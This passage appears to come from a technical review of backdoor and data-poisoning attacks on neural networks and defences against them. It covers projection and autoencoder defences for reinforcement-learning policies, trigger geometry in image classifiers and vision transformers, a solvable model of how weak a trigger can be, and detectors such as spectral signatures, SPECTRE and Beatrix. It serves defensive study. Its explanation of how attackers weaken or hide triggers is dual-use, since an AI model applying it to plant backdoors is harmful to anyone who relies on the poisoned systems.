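Without an attack, projection cut the policy's score by about half. Under attack, it recovered 45% to 52% of the score the policy had lost. The damage projection does to ordinary observations seems to limit recovery in these games, since scores with projection were about the same with and without the attack in two of the three games.

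Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and Bharti and colleagues had restored clean performance in Breakout. The amount of clean data may explain some of the gap. In the runs that Yu and colleagues timed, the projection defence had ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, little more than half the observations that Bharti and colleagues used for Breakout.

### Triggers on the telemetry that the policy uses

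Uddin and colleagues then used the whole change as the trigger, including the part inside the clean subspace. They compared projection with a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to restore corrupted inputs after compressing them through a narrow layer (here, 24 numbers). They trained it only on clean windows.

| Attack | Off-subspace fraction | Share of squared length outside | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
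|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 45% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 20% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 13% | 0.0% | 100% |

Recovery with projection falls as the fraction falls, and Uddin and colleagues conclude that the fraction is the "sole predictor" of recovery. Four points cannot support that conclusion. Two of them are practically zero, so the only evidence for a gradual relation is one attack in the middle, SleeperNets. Its recovery figure is also unstable, at 22.1% here but 7.5% in another comparison that appears to use the same subspace and trigger.

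BadRL also caused less than half the loss of the other attacks. Its return under attack was −2.2, which by the arithmetic above means the policy took the harmful action in only about half of the steps. A backdoor that fires half the time may be easier to suppress. BadRL's trigger was also a "sparse patch", although Uddin and colleagues say all four attacks degrade the telemetry with the same operation. They do not explain how one operation produces fractions from 36% to 98.5%.

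A ratio alone also probably cannot predict whether a backdoor fires. Making a trigger ten times as long leaves $\eta$ unchanged but makes the remnant inside the subspace ten times as long. Whether the backdoor fires depends on the remnant's length, its direction, and how strongly the network reacts to it. In BadRL's case, a remnant 17% as long as the trigger was not enough to activate the backdoor.

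Experiments on images support this objection. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of trigger and gave the defender an unrealistic amount of information: 5,000 pairs of representations of the same image with and without the trigger. The defender used these pairs to find the main direction in which the trigger moved the representations, then projected it out. Attack success fell to 14% for a pasted patch, but stayed at 68% for a slight warping of the image, 89% for a faintly blended picture and 94% for a wave pattern.

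The geometry was nearly the same in all four cases. The direction that the defender removed had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the weights that the network uses to score the target class. What differed was how far ahead the target class was. Removing the direction lowers the target class's score and may raise another class's score, and the prediction changes only if these two effects together exceed the original lead. The lead minus the two effects had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. (A strong correlation is almost inevitable, because the quantity restates what it takes for a prediction to change.)

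Yu removed a known trigger direction, whereas ORAN-DEFEND keeps the clean directions, so these results do not test the off-subspace fraction itself. They show that projection can affect triggers with similar geometry very differently, depending on how confident the network is.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* demonstrated in July 2024 that projection fails against a trigger inside the clean subspace, before Uddin and colleagues described this limit as "previously uncharacterized". Its trigger was a brick missing from the wall in Breakout, in a position where normal play could not remove one. The image still looked like Breakout, and the missing brick was visible after projection. Adding clean data did not help, and neither did changing the number of directions, apart from a small improvement beyond 25,000 directions. Uddin and colleagues add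 a measurement of how much of each trigger lies outside the clean subspace.

### Fitting the subspace to contaminated telemetry

Someone screening an untrusted training set may have no clean data for fitting the subspace. Uddin and colleagues came closest to this situation in a test where 10% of the fitting windows contained the trigger. They kept the number of windows and directions the same and measured recovery again.

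| Attack | Trigger on the telemetry, clean fit | Trigger on the telemetry, contaminated fit |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| SleeperNets | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Q-Incept | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| TrojDRL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contamination made projection fail against BadRL, the only one of these attacks it had stopped. Uddin and colleagues explain that the contaminated subspace came to include the trigger's direction, much as attackers of internet traffic monitors had tilted the normal subspace toward their own route.

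A rough calculation suggests this can happen easily. With 4 directions kept, the discarded "energy" was 42.5. If this is variance, out of a total of 160, then the 5th to 20th directions together have at most 42.5, so the 20th has at most 2.7. A fixed trigger in 10% of the windows adds $0.09\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along its own direction, so if the trigger is longer than about 5.4, its direction would rank among the top 20. Such a trigger need not be extreme, since a typical clean window lies about 12.6 from the mean.

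The explanation does not fit Q-Incept, where contamination raised recovery from 0% to 33%, because a subspace that has absorbed more of the trigger should protect the policy less. Variation between runs may explain part of the increase, given the gap between the two figures for SleeperNets, but that gap was only about 15 points.

When triggers were confined outside the clean subspace, recovery stayed at 100% for all four attacks after contamination. Uddin and colleagues take this as a sign that projection tolerates mild contamination, but they also report that the contaminated and clean subspaces were about 79° apart on average. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces in 160 dimensions would be about 72° apart. If the 79° figure is right, the contaminated projection discarded nearly everything that the clean one kept, yet the policy still chose the right action. The most likely reason is that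 the policy defaults to the harmless action when its input contains little information, in which case the 100% recovery is not evidence of the subspace's quality.

These figures measure the policy's actions. Uddin and colleagues do not report the residual's AUROC after contamination, which someone searching a training set would need.

### Detecting the triggers that projection could not remove

The table compares the residual with a small neural network on the three attacks that projection failed to stop.

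| Attack | Residual AUROC, trigger confined outside | Residual AUROC, trigger on the telemetry | Neural network AUROC, trigger on the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Q-Incept | 0.98 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| TrojDRL | 0.98 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

For TrojDRL, triggered windows had a lower average residual than clean ones. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the part of the trigger inside the subspace, but only the part outside it can lower a residual. The AUROC was 0.53, so a randomly chosen triggered window scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 53% of the time. This and the lower average can both be true if a few clean windows have very large residuals that raise the clean average.

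Unlike the residual, the neural network had labels and hand-built features. The features included ratios between measurements and checks that the measurements were physically consistent, which are well suited to detecting a trigger that lowers the bitrate while the signal stays strong. Uddin and colleagues tested the network on episodes held out of training, so it had not simply memorized the windows. But they did not report a linear classifier trained on the same labels, so the perfect score cannot be credited to nonlinearity.

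In the example with bitrate and signal quality, suppose the data are normally distributed and the trigger lowers both numbers by 3. The residual is the distance from the diagonal, which the trigger does not change, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A linear detector trained with labels would learn to score windows by their position along the diagonal. The trigger shifts windows by 3.1 standard deviations in that direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.985.

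This example does not require labels. Whitening with the clean covariance and scoring each window by its squared distance from the mean gives an AUROC of 0.95. The residual fails because it gives the trigger's direction a weight of zero, not because it is linear; the whitened score and SPECTRE's score are linear too. The whitened score would be weaker in 160 dimensions, since it would add up ordinary variation in all the other directions. Uddin and colleagues did not test this score.

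Yu tested that score on image representations, after fitting the mean and covariance to 2,000 clean images. Its AUROC averaged 0.981 over the four triggers and was lowest for warping, at 0.932. Three of the four triggers had survived projection even when the defender knew their direction, so a linear score can detect a trigger that a linear projection cannot remove.

The score did not work on every network. Yu repeated the experiment with eight network designs, at a threshold that flags about 10% of clean images. The score flagged 27% of triggered images on EfficientNet-B0 and 10% on VGG16, where it did no better than chance.

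The autoencoder is a fairer nonlinear comparison for projection than the labelled network is, because neither the autoencoder nor projection had seen a trigger. The autoencoder recovered at least 94.7%, compared with at most 22.1% for projection. This is plausibly because clean windows fill only part of the 20-dimensional subspace, and the autoencoder moves a triggered window back toward that part, whereas projection leaves any point in the subspace unchanged. Recovery is still the lenient measure described above, and an autoencoder that turned every strange window into a typical one would pass it. Uddin and colleagues did not use the autoencoder as a detector. Using its reconstruction error, the nonlinear counterpart of the residual, would have tested whether a nonlinear method without labels can find these triggers.

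A defender who can read the policy's internal activations can also check them for signs of a trigger. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested this in a game where an agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross made of ordinary lava squares. The defender recorded the normal range of each of 64 activations over 10,000 clean episodes, then counted how many left their range in each new episode. The best version of this detector flagged 92% of the episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without. The highest AUROC among the nine versions was 0.98.

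The defender could set the ranges without examples of the trigger, but needed them to pick the best version. The detector checked each activation separately. The trigger consisted entirely of things that belong in the game, but the policy had learned to react to it, and that reaction was visible in single activations.

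## When training gives a trigger its own direction, and when it does not

Training often makes a network react strongly to a trigger that looks faint or familiar, as it did with the lava cross. The reaction can shift the representation far along one direction. Linear detectors depend on that shift, but it reveals the poisoned examples only if the clean examples of the target class lie somewhere else.

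### Why a network amplifies a trigger

In the set of car and cat photographs, every image with a white square has the label "cat". No shape, color or background predicts a label as reliably. During training, a stronger response to the square therefore reduces the network's error on all the poisoned images at once.

The last layer of an image classifier usually gives each class a score $w_k^\top r$, where $r$ is the representation, and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose "car" leads "cat" by 8 for a certain photograph, and the trigger changes the representation by $\delta$. The prediction becomes "cat" only if

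$$(w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{car}})^\top\delta>8 .$$

If the difference between the two weight vectors has length 2, the representation has to move more than 4 units along it. The trigger must cause this shift for many different cars, and a simple way is to move all their representations a similar distance in the same direction.

This condition only puts the triggered cars on the same side of the boundary as the genuine cats. It doesn't require the two groups to be separate. Any gap between them comes from other information the representation retains, such as the presence of the square or the absence of fur. If the last hidden layer kept only the information needed to name the class, triggered cars and genuine cats would coincide. The backdoor would still work perfectly, but no detector could find the poison from this layer. Backdoors therefore often produce latent separation, the tendency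 of poisoned and clean examples of one class to form separate groups in the representation, but a backdoor can work without it.

### How perpendicular and how linear backdoors are

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured two properties that might explain why defenses work on some attacks and fail on others. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 13 kinds of backdoor, assuming the attacker can control the training as well as the data.

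The networks learned the backdoors early. After 10 of 100 passes through the data, every backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered images, while accuracy on clean images was still between 68% and 82%. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat training as two tasks, the backdoor first and ordinary classification second.

This raises the question of why the later training doesn't erase the backdoor. If training changes the network's parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the output for a triggered input $x$ changes by approximately

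$$\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\Delta\theta .$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the output $f(x)$. If later changes to the parameters are perpendicular to this gradient, the output stays the same and the backdoor remains.

Zhang and colleagues measured **orthogonality** as the angle between the average training gradient for a batch of clean images and the average for a batch of triggered ones. They follow earlier work in counting about 70° as orthogonal. This is lenient, since vectors 70° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.34, and two unrelated directions in a space with millions of parameters would be almost exactly 90° apart.

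The linearity score measures how well a linear regression predicts the change in each layer's output from the change in its input. The regression was fitted to the changes caused by adding random noise to the inputs of the neurons that respond most strongly to poisoned images. The score is the share of the output's variation that the regression explains, so 1 means a perfectly linear response.

The table gives both scores at the end of training for nine of the attacks, and the share of poisoned images that two linear detectors caught.

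| Attack | Trigger | Linearity | Angle | Caught by spectral signatures | Caught by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.99 | 79° | 100% | 100% |
| TrojanNN | Patch | 1.00 | 75° | 0% | 100% |
| Blend | Faint overlaid pattern | 1.00 | 73° | 60% | 100% |
| Lira | Invisible noise | 1.00 | 73° | 0% | 80% |
| SIG | Fence-like pattern | 0.77 | 72° | 80% | 100% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.82 | 65° | 80% | 100% |
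| DFST | Image filter | 0.79 | 64° | 100% | 100% |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 0.88 | 61° | 0% | 0% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 0.68 | 43° | 0% | 80% |

A network without a backdoor had a linearity score of 0.47 and an angle of 42°. Seven of the 13 attacks had linearity scores of at least 0.99 and angles of 70° or more. The other six (Reflection, SIG, WaNet, Composite and two attacks that use image filters) had lower scores, although SIG's angle was still 72°. Composite's angle was almost the same as the clean network's, perhaps because its trigger consists of features that the network also needs for ordinary classification.

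There is only weak evidence that statistical detectors do best against highly linear attacks, though Zhang and colleagues expected this and conclude that their results support it. Spectral signatures caught an average of 63% of the poisoned images in the seven most linear attacks and 60% in the other six. The averages were 97% and 80% for SPECTRE and 85% and 67% for activation clustering, but two of the six less linear attacks, Reflection and Composite, account for the whole difference. SPECTRE and activation clustering caught every poisoned image in the other four.

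One reason may be that the linearity score measures how part of the network responds to noise, whereas a detector depends on where the poisoned images lie relative to clean images of the same class.

The detection rates may also rest on very few images. For spectral signatures and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, nearly all the rates are multiples of 20%. The false-alarm rates change with them, as they would if each detector removed 70 images from a set of 1,000 clean images and five poisoned ones. The 80% for WaNet would then be four images out of five. On traffic signs, both detectors caught 83% of the poisoned images from the Reflection and Composite attacks, but also flagged about 30% of clean images.

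These properties depend on whether the attacker controls training or can only contribute data. WaNet's published version includes special training. When Zhang and colleagues used its warping pattern without that training, linearity rose from 0.82 to at least 0.93, but the angle was still only 60° to 64°. An attacker who can only contribute data may therefore produce a more linear backdoor than the table suggests.

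Backdoors that work only on images from one source class had much smaller angles. The angle was between 47° and 53° for patch, blended and warping triggers, while linearity remained between 0.82 and 0.99. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network has to use features of the source class as part of the trigger, so the backdoor shares more of its computation with ordinary classification. Tang and colleagues designed SCAn for these attacks.

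### One direction in a vision transformer

Experiments that add or remove a single direction give more direct evidence that a backdoor can depend on it. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector, called a token. Each layer adds a vector to each token, and an extra "class token" collects the information for the prediction.

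Karayalçin and colleagues took training images, added the trigger to a copy of each, and recorded the activations for both versions. The average difference is the trigger's direction $\hat r$, here scaled to length one. They then changed every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens to

$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^\top W,$$

so that none of them could write anything along $\hat r$.

Across 33 networks, removing the trigger's direction reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Success fell below 5% for every attack except a blended trigger on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction to all the tokens of clean images made the networks classify 93.7% of those images as the target class.

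This result is much better than Yu's on CIFAR-10, where three of four backdoors survived the removal of a known trigger direction. Karayalçin and colleagues removed the direction from every layer that could write it, so later layers could not restore it. That may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different kinds of network.

In two other transformer designs, adding a patch trigger's direction to the vector used for the prediction activated the backdoor only in the last few layers, while adding a warping trigger's direction worked from the middle layers onward. A defender who reads a single middle layer could therefore miss a backdoor that is obvious in the later layers.

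Karayalçin and colleagues stress that their method is not a defense, because it requires the trigger. It also compares each image with its own triggered copy. A defender who screens the "cat" class has an unlabeled mix of triggered cars and ordinary cats, and has to find the trigger's direction among all the ways cats differ from one another.

Suppressing one known trigger may not repair a network. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, fine-tuned backdoored networks until, in most cases, the original trigger worked about as often as chance. They found that other input patterns could still produce the target class. Some of these patterns may be ordinary adversarial examples, small changes to an input that can also mislead clean networks. A defender can avoid relying on such a repair by finding the poisoned examples and training a new network without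 them.

### A model that can be solved exactly

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, work out how strong a trigger must be for a model to learn it, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. Experiments with real networks don't show the required strength.

There are two classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and both have a bell-shaped spread with covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the class at $\mu$, shifts those examples by a trigger of length $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and gives them the other class's label. The poison fraction here is a share of the source class. After whitening, three numbers describe the problem:

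$$S=\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu},\qquad A=\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v},\qquad c=\frac{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}} .$$

$S$ is the strength of the genuine class signal and $A$ is the strength of the trigger, both in standard deviations of clean data. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between their directions. A clean classifier is right with probability $\Phi(S)$, the share of a standard bell curve below $S$, which is 93% for $S=1.5$.

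The learner is a single artificial neuron,

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+b,$$

and the sign of $f$ decides the class. A linear learner has $\beta=0$. A feature-learning one can also use the squared projection onto a direction $u$, which Seddik and Seddik set to the direction $\Sigma^{-1}v$, the one that responds most strongly to the trigger. This is an idealization, but when they trained $u$ along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. A squared projection is also what a linear detector computes, so the poisoned neuron has in effect learned to detect the trigger.

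Suppose the trigger is perpendicular to the class signal, so $c=0$. In the linear learner, a little poison tilts the weights along the trigger in proportion to $\pi A$. A triggered test input lies $A$ further along that direction, so its score moves in proportion to $\pi A^2$. In the feature learner, the poison creates a curvature $\beta$ proportional to $\pi A^2$. The squared projection of a triggered input is about $A^2$, so its score moves in proportion to $\pi A^4$.

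To keep the attack success rate constant as poison gets rarer, the attacker has to keep these products constant:

$$A_{\text{linear}}\propto\pi^{-1/2},\qquad A_{\text{feature}}\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear learner but only about 3.2 times as strong for the feature learner. When $\pi$ is small, the attack success rates are

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^4}{\pi A^4+4}\right).$$

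The table applies these formulas to an attack that succeeds 90% of the time when $S=1.5$. The last two columns give $\pi A^2$, which is roughly the variance the trigger adds to the target class in whitened data, where clean variance is 1.

| Poison fraction | Trigger strength, linear | Trigger strength, feature learning | Added variance, linear | Added variance, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
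| 1% | 25 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 | 6.3 | 0.035 |

Every attack that works this well on a linear learner adds the same variance to the input data, however rare the poison is, but for a feature learner the added variance falls in proportion to the square root of the poison fraction. Feature learning therefore makes a backdoor easier to plant and harder to detect from that variance.

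Even a linear test can still detect the trigger if there are enough poisoned examples. In whitened data, the added variance has to exceed the threshold $\sqrt{d/n}$ given earlier for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. With $m$ poisoned examples, the weakest trigger that reaches 90% success adds about $\sqrt{12.6\,m/n}$. Both quantities are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detection depends on whether $m$ exceeds about $d/12.6$. That is about five poisoned examples in 64 dimensions and about 240 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The calculation assumes that the defender knows the clean covariance, and it leaves out the extra offset from the wrong label.

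Seddik and Seddik checked the two exponents on image data, with poison fractions between 1% and 36%, and found slopes close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$. However, they sampled the data points from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, so this test still relied on the model's main assumption. Their neural network experiment is more informative. They compared a network with nearly fixed features to one whose features could change during training. On two sets of small grayscale images and on CIFAR-10, a weaker trigger was enough for the second network at every poison fraction.

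They also present the result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor is nearly constant. The theoretical model explains only part of that finding. The poison fraction fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest language models in that study. To compensate, a linear learner would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong and a feature learner one 2.2 times as strong, but the backdoor kept working without a stronger trigger.

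### Triggers that point toward the target class

When the trigger is not perpendicular to the class signal, it affects a network that has never seen any poison. In the solved model, a clean classifier assigns triggered inputs to the target class with probability

$$\Phi(-S-cA).$$

For $c=0$ and $S=1.5$, this probability is 6.7%, the classifier's ordinary error rate. A negative $c$ means the trigger points toward the target class. With $c=-0.5$ and $A=6$, the probability is 93% even without poisoning. The trigger is then strong evidence for the target class, like a cat's face pasted over a car. The attacker gains almost nothing by poisoning the data, and removing poisoned examples would not help the defender, because any accurate classifier would make the same mistake. Seddik and Seddik therefore don't count this as a backdoor.

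A trigger can use directions in which clean data vary a lot and still be perpendicular to the class signal. Lighting, for example, varies greatly between photographs but is little help in distinguishing a cat from a car. A particular change in lighting could lie entirely inside the clean subspace and leave no residual, so the residual test would miss it. A clean network would ignore the change, but it could still work as a backdoor if a poisoned network learned to treat it as a sign of the target class.

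Along a principal direction with standard deviation $\sigma$, a trigger of length $\alpha$ has whitened strength $A=\alpha/\sigma$. To reach the same whitened strength, a trigger in a direction with standard deviation 5 must therefore be five times as long as one in a direction with standard deviation 1. Seddik and Seddik describe this the wrong way round, as if shorter triggers were enough in high-variance directions, but their formula gives the opposite. Residual tests and whitened scores are most sensitive in the low-variance directions, where short triggers work best.

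### When a stronger trigger weakens the attack

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion about low-variance directions in a different way. They also found that making the trigger stronger in the training data can help the defender. They varied the trigger's strength $\alpha$ in the poisoned training examples but kept its strength at test time fixed, because a trigger such as a sticker on a road sign can only be so large.

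Their theory covers linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights, in cases where the number of coordinates is comparable to the number of examples. If training minimizes squared error, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger's direction is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{K\alpha}{L+M\alpha^2},$$

where $K$, $L$ and $M$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. The weight rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{L/M}$, and then falls toward zero.

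The weight falls because a strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to classify. Suppose a poisoned example needs a push of 10 to get the attacker's label. A training trigger of length 2 requires a weight of 5, while one of length 10 requires a weight of 1. If the test trigger has length 2, the classifier trained on the short trigger pushes the example by 10, but the one trained on the long trigger pushes it by only 2, which may not be enough.

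Accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the training trigger, because a stronger trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned examples without distorting how it treats ordinary ones. Flynn and colleagues saw the same patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. As the training trigger got stronger, clean accuracy increased, while attack success peaked at a moderate strength and then declined.

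In the solved model of Seddik and Seddik, a stronger trigger brings the attack closer to its maximum success rate. This doesn't contradict the previous point, because their model uses the same trigger strength in training and testing.

The defender's gain is a weaker attack, and Flynn and colleagues did not test whether the poison also becomes easier to detect. In the raw data it should, because the added variance grows with $\alpha^2$. In what the classifier computes, it may not. The training trigger moves the classifier's output by its length times its weight,

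$$\alpha\,h(\alpha)=\frac{K\alpha^2}{L+M\alpha^2},$$

which levels off at $K/M$. A detector that reads learned representations might therefore see little of the extra strength.

### When poison and clean data do not separate

Spectral signatures clearly failed in some early tests on new attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020; first released in 2019) introduced the hidden-trigger attack that Wang and colleagues later used. The poisoned images have the correct label and contain no visible trigger, and Saha and colleagues report that spectral signatures missed most of them.

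How the victim trains the network may explain much of this. Saha and colleagues describe a victim who takes a network that someone else has trained and tunes only its final layer. The representation is fixed before the victim trains on the poisoned data, so training cannot give the trigger its own direction. The victim is in the same position as the linear learner in the solved model, and a detector that uses this representation has no amplified signal to find.

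The size of the class was another obstacle. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 genuine ones, and the representation had 4,096 coordinates. By the threshold for whitened data, the poisoned group would need an offset of about 4.7 standard deviations before the top direction carried any information about it. Spectral signatures, however, don't whiten the data.

WaNet, the warping attack, is a less clear case. Nguyen and Tran, who introduced it in 2021, found that spectral signatures did not separate its poisoned images from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues later used the same method to catch 80% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10 and all of it on traffic signs, but they also flagged about 30% of the clean images. Karayalçin and colleagues disabled WaNet in vision transformers by removing a single direction. At least some networks therefore contain a linear trace of this trigger,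 but whether the direction of greatest variance reveals it probably depends on the network, the poison fraction and how the attacker trained the backdoor.

An attacker may also try to keep poisoned and clean samples from separating in the model's latent space. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2023), Qi, Xie and colleagues showed that this separation can shrink until covariance and clustering defenses miss most of the poison. A linear boundary fitted with labels for poisoned and clean samples still showed some difference, so a linear detector can fail because it lacks those labels, even when a linear difference exists.

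### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

The failures above concern particular detectors and attacks, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data, no detector can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 50 of the 5,000 cats in a training set wear a collar with a white tag, and no other image shows such a tag. A network may learn to associate the tag with the label "cat". Perhaps some owners happened to buy the same collar, or perhaps an attacker chose those 50 photographs so that anyone could later make the network output "cat" by holding up a white tag. The images and labels are identical in both cases, so any detector that examines only the training set must give the same result. If it flags the 50 images, it raises false alarms in the first case, and if it doesn't, it misses the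 attack in the second.

The argument applies to linear and nonlinear detectors, whatever the size of the network or the defender's computing power. Labels from other attacks help only if the new poison resembles the old in some way that natural features don't. A trusted clean set adds information, because if a large collection of trusted cats has no white tags, then white tags in the suspect data are suspicious. But this also assumes that the trusted cats are representative of clean cats in general.

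Every working detector must therefore rely on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. The spectral signatures method, for example, relies on a large offset between the two, and activation clustering relies on the poison forming a separate group. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that defenses often leave such assumptions unstated, and they propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

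They define a feature's strength by its effect on training. A feature is strong if adding one more example with it to a training set that has a given number of such examples makes the trained network noticeably more confident of the correct training label on other examples with the feature. A white square that alone determines the label should be strong, while a common but unreliable feature, such as grass in the background, should be weak.

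To measure these effects, the defender trains many networks on random subsets of the suspect data. For each example $j$, the defender then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output on $j$ from which other examples were in the subset. The coefficient $w_{ij}$ estimates how much including example $i$ supports the given label of example $j$. If the trigger is the strongest feature, the poisoned examples should support one another more than any other group of the same size does. The detector therefore looks for the group $G$ that maximizes

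$$\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G}w_{ij}.$$

Checking every possible group would take too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate search. They prove a guarantee for the approach under their assumption and report that the detector worked well in experiments on standard image attacks. It needs no trusted clean set and no examples marked as poison. Because it measures how examples influence each other across many networks, it also doesn't require poisoned and clean examples to separate in any one network's representation. However, training that many networks would take too much computation to be practical for a large language model.

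The assumption is plausible for the attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, because networks learned those backdoors long before they finished learning the ordinary task. It is less plausible when the trigger is faint or when clean data contain strong shortcuts. If a photographer's watermark appears on hundreds of horse pictures, it too can predict the label almost perfectly, and the detector may flag those pictures first. A defender might want to know about the watermark anyway, since anyone could add it to other pictures to make the network label them as horses.

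## Nonlinear measures that need no examples of poison

Linear detectors describe clean data by a mean, some directions and the variance along each. If clean data follow a curve, a trigger can move examples off the curve without changing anything that a linear detector measures. Several nonlinear detectors learn more complicated structure from clean examples alone. Their developers tested most of them on inputs to a deployed network. On training sets, simpler linear detectors often did as well or better.

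### Points on a parabola

Suppose each clean example has the coordinates $(t,\,t^2-1)$, where $t$ follows a standard normal distribution. The mean is $(0, 0)$, the variances are 1 and 2, and the covariance is zero because $t^3$ averages to zero. A cloud of points spread over two dimensions can have the same mean and covariance, even though these examples all lie on a parabola, where the first coordinate determines the second exactly.

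A trigger adds 1 to the second coordinate, moving each example to $(t,\,t^2)$. If the defender keeps both principal directions, the clean subspace is the whole plane and every residual is zero. If the defender keeps only the higher-variance direction, the residual is $|t|$, which the trigger doesn't change. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

A covariance test does even worse. It measures the squared distance from the mean after whitening, $x_1^2+x_2^2/2$, which is 0.5 for the clean point (0, −1). The trigger moves that point to the mean, (0, 0), so the distance falls to zero. In general, the trigger changes the squared distance by $t^2-\tfrac12$, so 52% of examples look more normal with the trigger than without it.

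| Test | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, one or two directions kept | distance from the clean subspace | 0.50 |
| Whitened distance | $x_1^2+x_2^2/2$ | 0.41 |
| Linear score fitted with marked poison | $x_2$ | 0.80 |
| Check of the curve | $\lvert x_2-x_1^2+1\rvert$ | 1.00 |

The curve check gives 0 for every clean example and 1 for every triggered one. It outperforms the labelled score without using any examples of poison, but only because we assumed the defender knows the curve. In practice, the defender has to estimate a shape in hundreds or thousands of dimensions from a few clean examples, and detectors differ mainly in how they estimate it.

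### Products of channel activations

An image network computes many grids of activations, called channels, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced Beatrix, a detector that checks how strongly pairs of channels are active in the same places. They designed it for attacks that give every image its own trigger, because such triggers may not move all the representations in one direction.

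Beatrix needs access to the network's activations and a few clean images of each class, usually 30.

1. Feed an image through the network and record the activation $v_{ik}$ of each channel $i$ at each position $k$ in one layer.
2. For every pair of channels, compute

$$G^{(p)}_{ij}=\Big(\sum_k v_{ik}^{\,p}\,v_{jk}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ these sums form the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between every pair of channels. Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. Ma and colleagues use $p$ from 1 to 4 in most experiments.

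3. For each of these numbers, find the median over the clean images of the predicted class and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. The clean range extends ten such deviations to either side.
4. Give the image a deviation of zero for every number inside its range and a relative excess for every number outside, then average them.
5. Flag the image if its average is higher than that of, say, 95% of clean images held back from step 3.

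Suppose two channels have activations (3, 1) or (1, 3) on clean images and (2, 2) on a triggered image. The triggered point lies halfway between the clean ones, so no linear score can rank it above both. But the product of the two activations is higher for the triggered image (4) than for either kind of clean image (3).

But products don't capture every nonlinear relation. On the parabola, all the products are zero at the triggered point (0, 0), and each is also close to zero for some clean points. Beatrix checks each product separately, so it would accept this point as clean. The curve relates the square of one coordinate to the other coordinate itself, and a separate range for each product cannot express that relation.

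Ma and colleagues tested detection on deployment inputs using 4,000 images from each dataset, half of them triggered. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of triggered images flagged with the share of flagged images that were triggered. When each image had its own trigger, Beatrix scored 99.8% on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.3% and 33.0% for SCAn. The gap was smaller with ordinary fixed triggers, where SCAn scored 91.4% and 93.5% and Beatrix scored 98.1% and 97.2%. SCAn also used clean images, but it has to accumulate triggered inputs before it can recognize them, which puts it at a disadvantage when inputs arrive one by one.

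Beatrix's best-known result is an F1 score of 91.1% for identifying the target classes of backdoored networks. To identify them, Beatrix splits each class by the deviation scores and tests whether the two parts come from the same distribution. The F1 score is weak evidence of how well Beatrix finds individual poisoned examples.

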